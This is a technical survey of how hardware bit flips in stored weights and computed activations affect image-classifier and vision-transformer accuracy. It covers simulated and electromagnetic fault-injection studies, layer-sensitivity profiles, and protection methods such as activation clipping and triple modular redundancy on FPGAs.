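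The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in the eight networks that classify digits. The same test on VGG16 would have taken about 942 days, so for the larger networks they measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images and flipped only exponent bits. For the ImageNet networks, they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 parameters.

In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the other, 99% were. Most networks had at least one flip that removed over 90% of the accuracy, which leaves a ten-class classifier about as accurate as guessing.

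These shares greatly overstate the risk from random faults, because they count a weight as vulnerable even if only its worst bit is dangerous. LeNet-5 has 28,879 vulnerable parameters, but only 28,902 of its nearly two million bits do this much damage when flipped. Almost every vulnerable parameter therefore has exactly one dangerous bit, and a random flip has about a 1.5% chance of hitting one. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues put the chance at 1.3% or more.

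### Why about half the weights were vulnerable

The researchers then varied the networks' design and training to see what changed the share of vulnerable parameters.

| Change to the network | Task | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReLU instead of ReLU | digits | 50.2% | 99.2% |
| Layers twice as wide | digits | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Layers twice as wide | small photographs | 46.7% | 46.8% |
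| Dropout | digits | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| Dropout | small photographs | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| Dropout and batch normalization | digits | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Dropout and batch normalization | small photographs | 46.8% | 46.0% |
| ReLU capped at 6 | digits | 50.2% | 1.4% |
| 8-bit integer parameters | digits (LeNet-5) | 49.0% | 0% |

The sign of the weight explains the figure of one half. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, and −0.05 into about −1.7 × 10³⁷. In a hidden layer, the incoming activations have already passed through a ReLU, so they are zero or positive. A huge positive weight therefore produces a huge positive sum, which the next ReLU passes on unchanged, and this value outweighs everything else in the following layer's sums. A huge negative weight produces a huge negative sum, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The network loses one of its features,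 roughly as if it had been pruned, and usually still works.

PReLU, a variant of ReLU, multiplies negative values by a small learned slope instead of setting them to zero. With a slope of one quarter, −10³⁷ remains a huge negative value, so negative weights become vulnerable too and the share of vulnerable weights doubles.

Negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers of LeNet-5. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error in the first layer resembles a corrupted input image. A simpler reason may be that pixel values are usually centred on zero, so a huge negative weight multiplied by a negative pixel adds a huge positive value to the sum.

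The last layer has no ReLU after it, but a hugely negative score there should only stop the network from choosing one class. With ten equally common classes, this reduces accuracy by about a tenth, which is right at the threshold for vulnerability. In a network with 1,000 classes, the same fault would reduce accuracy by only about a thousandth, which is below the threshold.

Doubling the width of the layers doubles the number of terms in many sums, which helps average out small errors but not an error of 10³⁷. The number of vulnerable parameters grew, from 10,972 to 42,812 in the digit classifier, but their share of all parameters stayed the same.

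Dropout (switching off random activations during training) and batch normalization (rescaling each channel of a layer's output) both tend to make the trained weights smaller. The flip still turns a weight of 0.005 into 1.7 × 10³⁶, although the researchers expected smaller weights to help. Batch normalization also does not adjust its scale to the fault, because after training it normally uses stored averages.

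Capping the activations works because it limits the size of the error. Adding the cap of 6 to an AlexNet trained without it reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 47.3% to 2.8%, but also reduced accuracy without faults from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap to the largest activation it normally produces kept the accuracy and left 5.3% of the parameters vulnerable. Neither cap protects the last layer.

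### Floating point flattens the layer profile

Hong and colleagues report vulnerable parameters per layer as counts, and single out only the first and last layers. Their ImageNet results show that the type of layer matters little in this format. VGG16's convolution layers hold about 11% of its weights, and 42% of the sampled parameters were vulnerable. Even if every convolution weight were vulnerable, at least 35% of the fully connected weights would also have to be vulnerable. In the fixed-point Ares profile, however, VGG16's first fully connected layer was far less fragile than the most fragile block of convolution layers.

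The two results are compatible. A limited error can fade or matter little, depending on where it occurs, whereas an error of 10³⁷ in almost any layer ruins the output. A yes-or-no threshold of 10% hides any remaining differences between layers. These differences reappeared when the researchers replaced most of LeNet-5's weights with single bits. Of the 623 parameters still vulnerable, 150 were in the first convolution layer and 420 in the last layer.

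### Electromagnetic pulses on a memory chip

All of these flips were simulated, but Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, produced physical faults with a small coil that sends an electromagnetic pulse into a chip. They compared 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights with 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights in four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11).

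The researchers targeted a 4 MB memory chip without error correction. They divided each network's weights into 4 MB segments and replaced one segment at a time with a version corrupted by a single pulse, which produced 352 damaged networks in all. A graphics card in a PC then ran each damaged network on 4,096 images. At the most sensitive spot on the chip, a pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes, so the experiment measures the effect of heavy local damage rather than that of a single flip.

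Every ResNet with floating-point weights dropped to near-chance accuracy, whichever segment the researchers corrupted. The table shows accuracy for the cases where they compared positions in the network.

| Network and weight format | Segments | No faults | First segment hit | Middle segment hit | Last segment hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
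| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 127 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 64 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 16 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

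VGG-11 gives the clearest comparison. In its usual layout, the first fully connected layer holds 103 million of the 133 million weights, so the middle segment lies inside that layer. With 8-bit weights, corrupting the middle segment did no measurable harm, while corrupting the first segment, which holds early convolution layers, destroyed the network's accuracy. This matches the order of layer sensitivity in the Ares profiles. With 32-bit floating-point weights, corrupting either segment destroyed the accuracy, which is consistent with the flat profile of Hong and colleagues.

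The apparent resilience of the last segment is less convincing, because at least part of the difference between front and back probably reflects the amount of damage. Breier and colleagues conclude that the ResNets are most sensitive at the front, but the last segment contains only the weights left over after the full segments. Going by the networks' usual sizes, it holds about 3.3 million weights in the 8-bit ResNet-18, 0.8 million in ResNet-34 and 0.4 million in ResNet-50. ResNet-18, which has by far the largest last segment, also lost by far the most accuracy.

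The kind of damage also favoured the integers. The pulses often turned whole bytes into eight ones, or seven ones followed by a zero. Four such bytes in a row make a 32-bit floating-point number of about −10³⁸ or a "not a number" code. In a signed 8-bit format, the same bytes mean −1 and −2 on a scale from −128 to 127, so the weight becomes almost zero. Breier and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited range of integers, which must explain much of it. But a fault that mainly flipped the top bit of each byte would have damaged the integer weights more.

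The experiment therefore confirms the predicted gap between floating point and integers, but not its size for random single flips.

### Faults in a working accelerator

In a second experiment, the same three researchers, Kučerák, Breier and Hou, aimed pulses at a small commercial accelerator while it held and ran a network. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports 256 trials for each of three networks, first with the pulse during the computation and then with the pulse one second before it.

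Accuracy fell below 5% in 18% to 31% of trials and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the network. The device gave no warning. In another 12% to 40% of trials, the device stopped working and needed a restart.

The two ResNets nearly always kept their normal accuracy or lost almost all of it, with at most 7 of 256 trials in between. Single-bit simulations in floating point produce a similar all-or-nothing pattern. VGG-11 lost only part of its accuracy in 41 of the trials with a pulse during computation. Kučerák and colleagues suspect that its wide fully connected layers absorb some errors, but they could not time the pulses precisely enough to tell which layer was running.

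In 12 of the 22 ResNet-50 collapses examined in detail, scores reached the limit of the number format and every image got the same label. In the other 10, the scores looked normal in size but most of the labels were wrong, so a check for implausibly large numbers at the output would have missed these collapses.

Simulated weight flips cannot reproduce the device failures, and some of the lasting collapses may have come from corrupted instructions or settings rather than weights. The rates come from one device, at a spot the researchers chose for its sensitivity, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in use.

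### Why the average and the worst case can point to different layers

Random injection estimates the average damage of a flip. A deliberate choice of bits looks for the maximum. If a layer has *N* bits and flipping bit *i* alone costs *dᵢ* in accuracy, then

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i\qquad\qquad\text{worst case}=\max_i d_i$$

Suppose every flip in layer A lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In layer B, one bit in 100,000 lowers accuracy by 90 points when flipped, and the others have no effect. The average damage is about 110 times as high in layer A, even though the most damaging flip is in layer B.

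Average damage is the right measure for accidental faults, and worst-case damage is the right one when an attacker can choose the bit. Bires and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that estimate a failure rate with a stated margin of error from searches for critical bits, which do not aim to produce such a rate.

The gap between average and worst-case damage is large even for sign flips, which change a weight by only twice its magnitude. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers, and in many of them 100,000 flips caused no consistent loss of accuracy. But two deliberately chosen flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%.

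*A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) reports where deliberately chosen flips fell in 8-bit networks. The table gives its results for ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, next to each part's share of the weights in the standard layout.

| Part of ResNet-20 | Share of weights | Share of chosen flips | Share of damage |
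|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution layer | 0.2% | 21.4% | 23.9% |
| Stage 1 (6 layers) | 5.2% | 28.3% | 49.1% |
| Stage 2 (6 layers) | 18.9% | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Stage 3 (6 layers) | 75.6% | 21.6% | 5.6% |
| Fully connected layer | 0.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

Three quarters of random flips land in stage 3, but the chosen flips did almost three quarters of their damage in the first layer and stage 1, which together hold about 5% of the weights. In VGG-11, the first convolution layer received 22% of the chosen flips and accounted for 51% of the damage, although it normally has only 1,728 of the network's more than nine million weights. Random flips at a fixed bit error rate would rarely hit a layer this small, which helps explain why the weakest point in the Ares profile of VGG16 was a later and much larger block.

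Much of the disagreement disappears when every layer receives the same number of random flips. Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs* (2021), did this with LeNet-5 in 32-bit floating point and found its two convolution layers more fragile than its three fully connected ones. They suggest this is because an error in an early layer has more layers left to spread through. They also cite Neggaz and colleagues, who found the opposite in a LeNet network and argued that the max-pooling step after each convolution layer hides errors. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so it can hide a value that has become too small but would pass on one that has become enormous.

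The layer where a flip does the most damage is not always an early one, and it can depend on how the network was trained. Hector and colleagues also tested a network of four fully connected layers, which use each weight only once per image, so reuse does not multiply a flip's effect. When they trained it with a low learning rate (the size of each training step), every chosen flip was in the last layer. When they trained the same design with a rate ten times higher, 56% were in the second layer and 24% in the last.

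Worst-case results also vary between copies of a network. In five copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting weights, the average number of chosen flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing ranged from 7 to 27. Any such number is an upper limit, since a better choice of bits might need fewer. For example, Galil and colleagues found that one sign flip chosen from the whole of ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, reduced its accuracy by 0.13%, while one chosen from the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

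### The weak points of 8-bit networks

Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters in their 8-bit LeNet-5, but they had converted every layer's parameters to 8 bits, whereas practical 8-bit networks usually keep their biases, the constants added to a layer's sums, as 32-bit integers. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that these small groups of high-precision numbers are the most fragile part of such networks. In ResNet18, the median accuracy loss from one random flip was zero in an 8-bit weight and 75 percentage points in a high-precision number.

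Flipping a high bit in a 32-bit bias changes the bias by far more than the layer's normal output, and a convolution layer adds that bias at every position in the image. In ResNet18, a flip in a high-precision number typically changed 54% of all activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

Uniform random injection rarely finds this weakness because most flips land in the 8-bit numbers, which make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six image classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested. In most of these networks, the median accuracy hardly changed after 64 random flips. The exception was DS-CNN, a small speech-command network that treats sound as an image. It keeps 9.7% of its parameter bits in 32-bit form, and random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of the runs.

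Damage is also concentrated among the ordinary weights. *SANAI* (2026), a proposal for storing error-correcting codes inside the weights, attributes most of the potential damage in a ResNet-18 to the top 1% of its weights. The layers containing them make up 24.8% of the network, so protecting whole layers covers about 25 times as many weights as necessary. With those layers protected, accuracy stayed at 95.0% when 6% of their bits flipped. But the test introduced no errors in the other layers, so it does not show that they are safe without protection.

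## Faults in the computed values of image classifiers: how errors grow or fade on the way to the output

The harm an activation fault causes depends on how later layers change the error. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) traced such errors through four image classifiers in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. The classifiers are now old, but the main protection method for computed values developed from this work.

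### One flip per image in a simulated chip

The simulated chip is an accelerator made of many small processing elements, each with a multiplier and an adder. Latches hold the numbers between steps, and the hardware reads each number only once. Li and colleagues flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 runs for each latch. In a second experiment, they flipped bits in the buffers of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design. A buffer keeps its contents for longer, so the chip can use the same wrong number many times.

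ConvNet, the smallest of the four networks, sorts small photographs into 10 classes with three convolution layers and two fully connected ones. The others sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet and CaffeNet, which are nearly identical, each have five convolution layers and three fully connected ones, and NiN has twelve convolution layers. All four use ReLU and max pooling.

Each network ran in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and in three fixed-point formats. Not counting the sign bit, the two 32-bit fixed-point formats have 5 and 21 bits before the binary point, and the 16-bit format has 5.

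A fault counted as silent data corruption if it changed the top class from that of the fault-free run. The researchers also tried other definitions, such as a change of more than 10% in the network's confidence, but these gave almost the same rates for networks with 1,000 classes.

The number format greatly affected how often a fault changed the prediction. In AlexNet, 7.19% of latch faults did so in the format with 21 integer bits, 0.38% in 32-bit floating point, and about 0.03% in the 32-bit format with 5 integer bits. Flipping bit 30 in CaffeNet changed the prediction 26.65% of the time with 21 integer bits, where that bit is worth about a million, and 0.22% of the time with 5, where it is worth 16. In floating point, only the high exponent bits were vulnerable.

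The table shows how often a flip in an Eyeriss buffer changed the prediction, using the 16-bit fixed-point format.

| Buffer | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer, shared by the whole chip | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Weight memory in each processing element | 3.17% | 2.87% | 4.13% |
| Input register | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Partial-sum register | 0.06% | 0.17% | 0.00% |

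The weight memory is the most sensitive, as expected, because convolution reuses its weights. The ratios are uncertain, because 0.03% of 3,000 trials is a single failure. The weight memories are also much larger than the latches. In NiN, Li and colleagues estimate 3.9 failures per billion hours from the weight memories and 0.004 from the latches.

ConvNet's buffer figures, which range from 28% to 71%, are hard to explain. Only 6 of the 16 bits in this format are sign or integer bits, and the researchers report that flips in the fraction bits are harmless. If so, at most 37.5% of random flips could change the prediction.

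### Why position matters

Suppose a fault adds an error δ to the activations of layer ℓ in a network of L layers. To first order, the class scores *z* change by

$$\Delta z\approx J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,\delta$$

where each *J* is the matrix of derivatives of one later layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. If class *c* has the highest score, class *j* is the runner-up and only activation *aᵢ* is wrong, the runner-up overtakes when

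$$\delta_i\,\frac{\partial(z_j-z_c)}{\partial a_i}>z_c-z_j$$

The size of the error δᵢ depends on the number format, the affected bit and the original value. The derivative depends on the position of the fault, and the gap on the right of the formula depends on the image. An error in an early layer is multiplied by more factors than one in a late layer, so whether early faults are more or less harmful than late ones depends on whether those factors mostly enlarge or shrink errors.

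A ReLU multiplies a small error in its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if it is negative. Max pooling multiplies a small error by 1 if it is in the largest value in a window and by 0 if it is in any other value.

In an example network with three layers, the first layer computes (−1, 2, 3, 1). After a ReLU, pooling keeps the larger value of each pair, which gives *p* = (2, 3). The second layer computes *h₁* = *p₁* + *p₂* and *h₂* = 2*p₂* − *p₁*, and another ReLU gives *h* = (5, 4). The third layer computes the scores A = 2*h₁* − *h₂* = 6 and B = 2*h₂* − *h₁* = 3, and the network chooses A.

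| Fault in the first layer's output | After ReLU and pooling | Score A | Score B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 6 | 3 | A |
| First value, −1 becomes 1 | (2, 3) | 6 | 3 | A |
| Third value, 3 becomes 5 | (2, 5) | 6 | 9 | B |
| Fourth value, 1 becomes 33 | (2, 33) | 6 | 93 | B |

The faults in the first and third values are the same size, +2. The ReLU reduces the first error from 2 to 1, because it outputs 1 instead of the correct 0. Pooling then removes this error by selecting the larger value, 2. The error in the third value survives pooling, and the later layers triple it, raising B's score by 6 relative to A's, which is more than the gap of 3 between them.

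The first-order formula fails for the fourth value. This value is smaller than the 3 it is pooled with, so its derivative is zero and the formula predicts that an error in it has no effect. But an error of +32 makes it the larger value, so pooling passes it on instead of the 3. For a network of ReLUs and max pooling, the formula is exact until the error switches a ReLU on or off or changes which value pooling selects, and flips in high bits often do this. Derivatives can also be noisy or close to zero, which is another reason for caution about sensitivity estimates based on them (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024, *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*).

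### Masking and normalization in the four networks

Pooling and ReLUs masked 84% of the faults in AlexNet before they reached the last layer. Faults in the first convolution layer were the most likely to reach it, with a propagation rate of 19.4%, compared with 1.6% for the fifth. Yet faults in the first two layers were the least likely to change the prediction. The prediction evidently depends more on the size of the errors than on the number of values they reach.

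Li and colleagues attribute the low fault sensitivity of the first two layers in AlexNet and CaffeNet to the local response normalization that follows each of them. It divides each value by a factor that grows with the squares of the values at the same position in neighbouring feature maps. With AlexNet's usual settings, this factor grows faster than the value when the value is large, so a corrupted value of 30,000 comes out below 20. NiN and ConvNet don't use this normalization, and their convolution layers were about equally sensitive.

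The four networks differ in many ways, so comparing them gives weak evidence for the effect of normalization, and the researchers did not retest AlexNet without it. They also measured the distance between faulty and correct activations after a fault in the first layer. This distance fell sharply after normalization in AlexNet and CaffeNet but stayed roughly level in the other two networks. That result supports their explanation, but the explanation does not extend to batch normalization, whose scale is fixed after training.

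The fully connected layers were more sensitive than the convolution layers. Each of their values feeds every output of the next layer, and few or no later steps could remove an error. Their values are also smaller. AlexNet's first layer normally produces values between about −690 and 660, and its last layer between −6 and 16, so an erroneous value of 100 would be within the normal range in the first layer but far above it in the last.

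Whether faults in later layers are more likely to corrupt the output depends on the network. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) state that they are in a retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. In *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020) flipped one random bit in the output of one layer at a time. The last layer was the most critical in a small traffic-sign classifier. In VGG16 and VGG19, however, the first max-pooling layers were the most critical, and the convolution layers became less critical with depth. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the early pooling layers are vital for extracting features. A flip in a pooling layer's output also occurs after the max operation, which might otherwise have discarded it.

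### Clipping values to their normal range

In AlexNet with 16-bit floating point, about 80% of the corrupted values that changed the prediction lay outside their layer's normal range, compared with fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues therefore proposed checking every layer's output against its fault-free range plus a 10% margin. In number formats that can represent values well outside the normal range, this check caught 92.5% of the harmful faults in the three ImageNet networks. But it only detects faults, so the system then has to repeat the computation.

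*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that limits errors as they occur by capping the output of each activation function. Hong and colleagues had already used such caps against weight faults. Ranger sets each cap to the largest output recorded when the fault-free network runs on about a fifth of the training images. A capped value is still wrong, but usually by an amount the network can tolerate.

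Ranger also applies the limit of each activation function to a pooling layer that follows it. Suppose a ReLU never exceeds 10 and the next ReLU can reach 1,000. If a fault turns a pooled value of 2 into 1,026, the second ReLU's limit reduces it only to 1,000. Clipping the pooling output at 10 removes most of the error before it spreads.

Chen and colleagues injected bit flips into the outputs of individual operations in six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. Silent corruption means a wrong class for the classifiers and an angle that is off by more than a threshold for the steering networks. The steering networks' rates below are averages over thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees.

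| Test | Silent corruption without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip, 32-bit fixed point | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| All eight networks, one flip, 16-bit fixed point | 15.11% | 0.93% |
| Two classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Comma.ai steering network, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% |

None of the networks lost accuracy in fault-free runs. Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by 0.53%, but it increased the average running time on GPUs by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

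The rates without Ranger are unusually high, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be in many deployed networks. The 16-bit format, for example, has 14 integer bits, which give it far more range than most layers need. In the 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues report that a random activation fault changed the prediction only 0.15% to 0.8% of the time in six classifiers with 8-bit integers.

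*FT-ClipAct* uses a similar limit but sets any value above it to zero. It also tunes each layer's limit, which always ends up below the largest normal value. The experiments injected faults into stored weights and measured accuracy instead of silent corruption. At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, AlexNet's average accuracy on small photographs was 51.2% without protection and 69.4% with it, compared with 72.8% without faults. At the same rate, protection raised VGG-16's accuracy by about 69 percentage points. The paper reports no running-time measurements.

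Clipping and zeroing suit different conditions. When Chen and colleagues tried zeroing in VGG16, the network gave wrong outputs for three of five inputs, though the test was too small to prove much. Zeroing does harm when an unusually large value is correct. With many faults at once, however, clipping leaves many wrong values at the maximum, and zero is closer to what most of them should have been. *FitAct* (2021) compared methods on a VGG16 for small photographs and found that Ranger stopped working at fault rates above 10⁻⁷ and *FT-ClipAct* at rates above 10⁻⁶. *FitAct*'s own method, which gives each neuron its own limit, kept accuracy acceptable at 10⁻⁵.

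The small example shows why a single limit for the whole layer can be too loose. With a limit of 3.5, the corrupted 33 becomes 3.5 and A still wins by 6 to 4.5. If some other value in the layer normally reaches 6, the shared limit has to be 6, and B wins by 12 to 6.

### What clipping cannot catch

Clipping does not correct an error that stays within the normal range. If the limit is 6, for example, a 3 that has become a 5 passes through unchanged. Clipping also does not correct values that are too small. This is a serious gap for worn arithmetic units, since about half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU defects were zeros.

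The last layer needs separate protection because its values are the class scores, and a moderate error can reorder them. Chen and colleagues injected no faults there after finding that clipping did not help. They suggest computing this layer twice, which adds little computation because the layer holds only 0.0047% of the values in VGG16 that a fault could hit.

Limiting the computed values helps less in tasks that need an exact number than in classification. The Dave network outputs its steering angle in radians through an arctangent, which turns small errors into large changes of angle. After retraining it to output degrees, Chen and colleagues still measured silent corruption rates of several percent. Lowering the limit to the 99.9th percentile of normal values cut the average rate to 2.9%, but raised the average steering error in fault-free runs from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees.

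A real fault in a GPU can also corrupt many of a convolution's outputs together, in a line, a block or a scattered set. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, used such fault patterns, derived from neutron-beam experiments and detailed chip simulations. They trained a ResNet44 with a ReLU capped at 6, injected faults during training, and moved the capped ReLU ahead of batch normalization. In the usual order, corrupted values enter normalization first and distort the averages it learns during training. Together, the three changes reduced mispredictions under faults from 37.5% to 3.7% on small photographs, with no extra running time.

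In *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025) also used fault models based on GPU hardware to test five protection methods on five convolutional networks. Range restriction did best overall, but it masked the effects of faults in at most 58% of cases, well below the 97% reduction that Chen and colleagues measured with single flips. Ranger increased running time by up to 7.54%. Results also depended on where the faults were. ResNet18 with a ReLU capped at 6 lost at most 13% of its accuracy to weight faults, but over 35% to faults in computed values.

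### Newer injection studies and vision transformers

Large errors are still the main danger in newer experiments, but the most sensitive layer differs between networks. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) flipped one bit in each of 1% of the numbers in one layer at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on 512 ImageNet photographs. All the networks used 16-bit fixed-point numbers.

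| Network | Most sensitive layer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | second convolution | 57.9 |
| ResNet18 | first convolution | 39.3 |
| SqueezeNet | first convolution | 31.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1×1 convolution in the second bottleneck block | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | last fully connected layer | 18.3 |

AlexNet's first two layers, the safest in the 2017 results, are the most fragile in these. The reason may be a lack of local response normalization, since the parameter count matches the standard PyTorch version of AlexNet, which leaves it out. The number of flips also differs. In that version, 1% of the first layer's outputs is about 1,900 values and 1% of the last layer's is 10, so large early layers receive far more flips. The scores also average weight faults and activation faults, so they cannot show which kind makes a layer fragile.

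Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as tokens, as a language model does with words. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared four of them with ResNet18 and ResNet50, all in 8-bit integers, by flipping bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions. ResNet18 began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the transformer Swin-T at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Swin-T also performs roughly two and a half times as many multiplications, so it tolerated about seven times as many flips per image before losing accuracy.

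Xue and colleagues compared parts of a network by keeping one part free of faults and measuring how much accuracy returned. The transformer blocks differed less from one another than the layers of the ResNets did. The researchers suggest that attention, which draws on the whole image, evens out the effect of errors. They also point out that the blocks perform similar amounts of computation, so each receives a similar number of flips.

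Within the blocks, the feed-forward part was the most fragile. Xue and colleagues attribute attention's greater resilience to its softmax step, which turns the match scores into fractions between 0 and 1 and so limits any error in them. This can explain only part of the difference, because the outputs of the value and output projections do not pass through the softmax. The feed-forward part probably also suffers from having more places for faults to occur, since in a standard block it has about twice as many weights as the attention part and performs about twice as many multiplications with them.

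Transformers also do more arithmetic in their nonlinear steps than the ResNets do. Softmax and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, need several multiplications and additions for each value, and faults in them reduce accuracy more than faults in the ResNets' ReLUs. A protection scheme designed for convolutional networks can therefore miss these faults if it covers only the large matrix multiplications.

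The ranking of vision transformers changes when the faults are in stored weights. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) flipped bits other than the top exponent bit in 32-bit floating-point weights. The Swin model lost accuracy more abruptly than ViT and DeiT, the other two designs tested, even though Swin-T had been among the more tolerant networks when the faults were in computed values.

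## From measurement to protection: an FPGA, a convolutional network and a particle-detector chip

A layer profile helps an engineer decide what to protect, but the decision also depends on how many faults each layer will receive and how much overhead protecting it would add.

### Spending a protection budget

Suppose that protecting part *i* of a network prevents *fᵢ* failures a year and costs *cᵢ* in chip area, running time or energy. With a total budget *B*, the engineer looks for the set *S* of parts that achieves

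$$\max_S\sum_{i\in S}f_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in S}c_i\le B$$

Here *fᵢ* is the part's exposure times its sensitivity, minus the failures the protection misses. A simple rule is to rank the parts by *fᵢ*/*cᵢ*, the failures prevented per unit of overhead, and protect them in that order until the overhead limit is reached.

The following network is invented. Its cost is extra chip area, and its protection catches every fault.

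| Layer | Faults per year | Chance that a fault causes a failure | Failures per year | Extra area to protect it | Failures prevented per 1% of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| B | 400 | 10% | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| C | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 30% | 2 |
| D | 800 | 1% | 8 | 16% | 0.5 |

Layer A is by far the most sensitive, but it is so small that few faults hit it. Protecting it also takes a lot of extra area for its size, because its arithmetic circuits need full copies, whereas B is mostly memory, which needs only a few check bits. With 40% extra area available, an engineer who chooses layers by sensitivity protects A and B, has too little area left for C, and adds D instead. This prevents 58 of the 118 yearly failures. If the engineer chooses by failures prevented per unit of added area, the same budget goes to B and C and prevents 100.

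The rule can miss the best selection. With 30% extra area, it selects B and then A, which together prevent 50 failures, although C alone would prevent 60. Such losses become small when protecting each part takes only a small fraction of the available extra area. Adding up the *fᵢ* also assumes that a single fault causes each failure.

If the number of faults and the overhead of protection both grow in proportion to a layer's size, as they do with check bits, the best layer to protect is the one with the highest sensitivity per flip. Layer A is a poor choice only because its protection adds so much overhead for the few faults it receives.

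### Triplicating one layer on an FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A configuration memory determines what each logic block computes and how the blocks connect, so a flipped bit there changes the circuit itself. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, protected individual layers against such flips with triple modular redundancy. Three copies of the layer perform the same computation, and a voter passes on the majority value.

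The researchers used two very small networks. One identifies iris species from measurements of the flower and has 19 weights. The other recognizes handwritten digits with about 94% accuracy and has 1,848 weights. They placed each layer in its own region of the chip, so they knew which layer each bit flip affected. In the iris network they flipped every configuration bit of the logic and wiring, one at a time, and in the digit network they injected about 13 million random faults.

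An error counted as critical if it changed the predicted class and as tolerable if it changed only the output values. Tolerable errors were about four times as common as critical ones in the iris network, and most errors in the digit network were also tolerable. The iris network was most vulnerable in its hidden layer. In the digit network, faults in the last fully connected layer were the most likely to reach the output.

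The researchers triplicated these two layers and exposed the chips to neutron beams, in doses equivalent to more than a million years of natural radiation.

| Triplicated part | Extra resources | Faults masked |
|---|---|---|
| Iris network, hidden layer | 45% | 68% |
| Iris network, everything | about 200% | 94% |
| Digit network, last layer | 8% | about 40% |
| Digit network, everything | about 200% | not tested, because it did not fit on the chip |

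In the iris network, triplicating the hidden layer masks 1.5% of the faults for each 1% of extra resources. Also triplicating the rest of the network masks another 26% of the faults but requires a further 155% in resources, so it masks about 0.17% of the faults for each extra 1%.

The digit network has an even better ratio, with 5% of the faults masked for each 1% of resources. But critical errors fell by only 14%, so most of the errors the protection removed were probably tolerable. Libano and colleagues had chosen the layer because its faults were likely to reach the output. They might have chosen a different layer if they had ranked them by critical errors alone.

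A layer's area on an FPGA largely determines both how many configuration bits a particle can hit and how many hardware resources a copy of the layer needs, so the share of a layer's bit flips that cause critical errors is a reasonable guide to which layers to protect.

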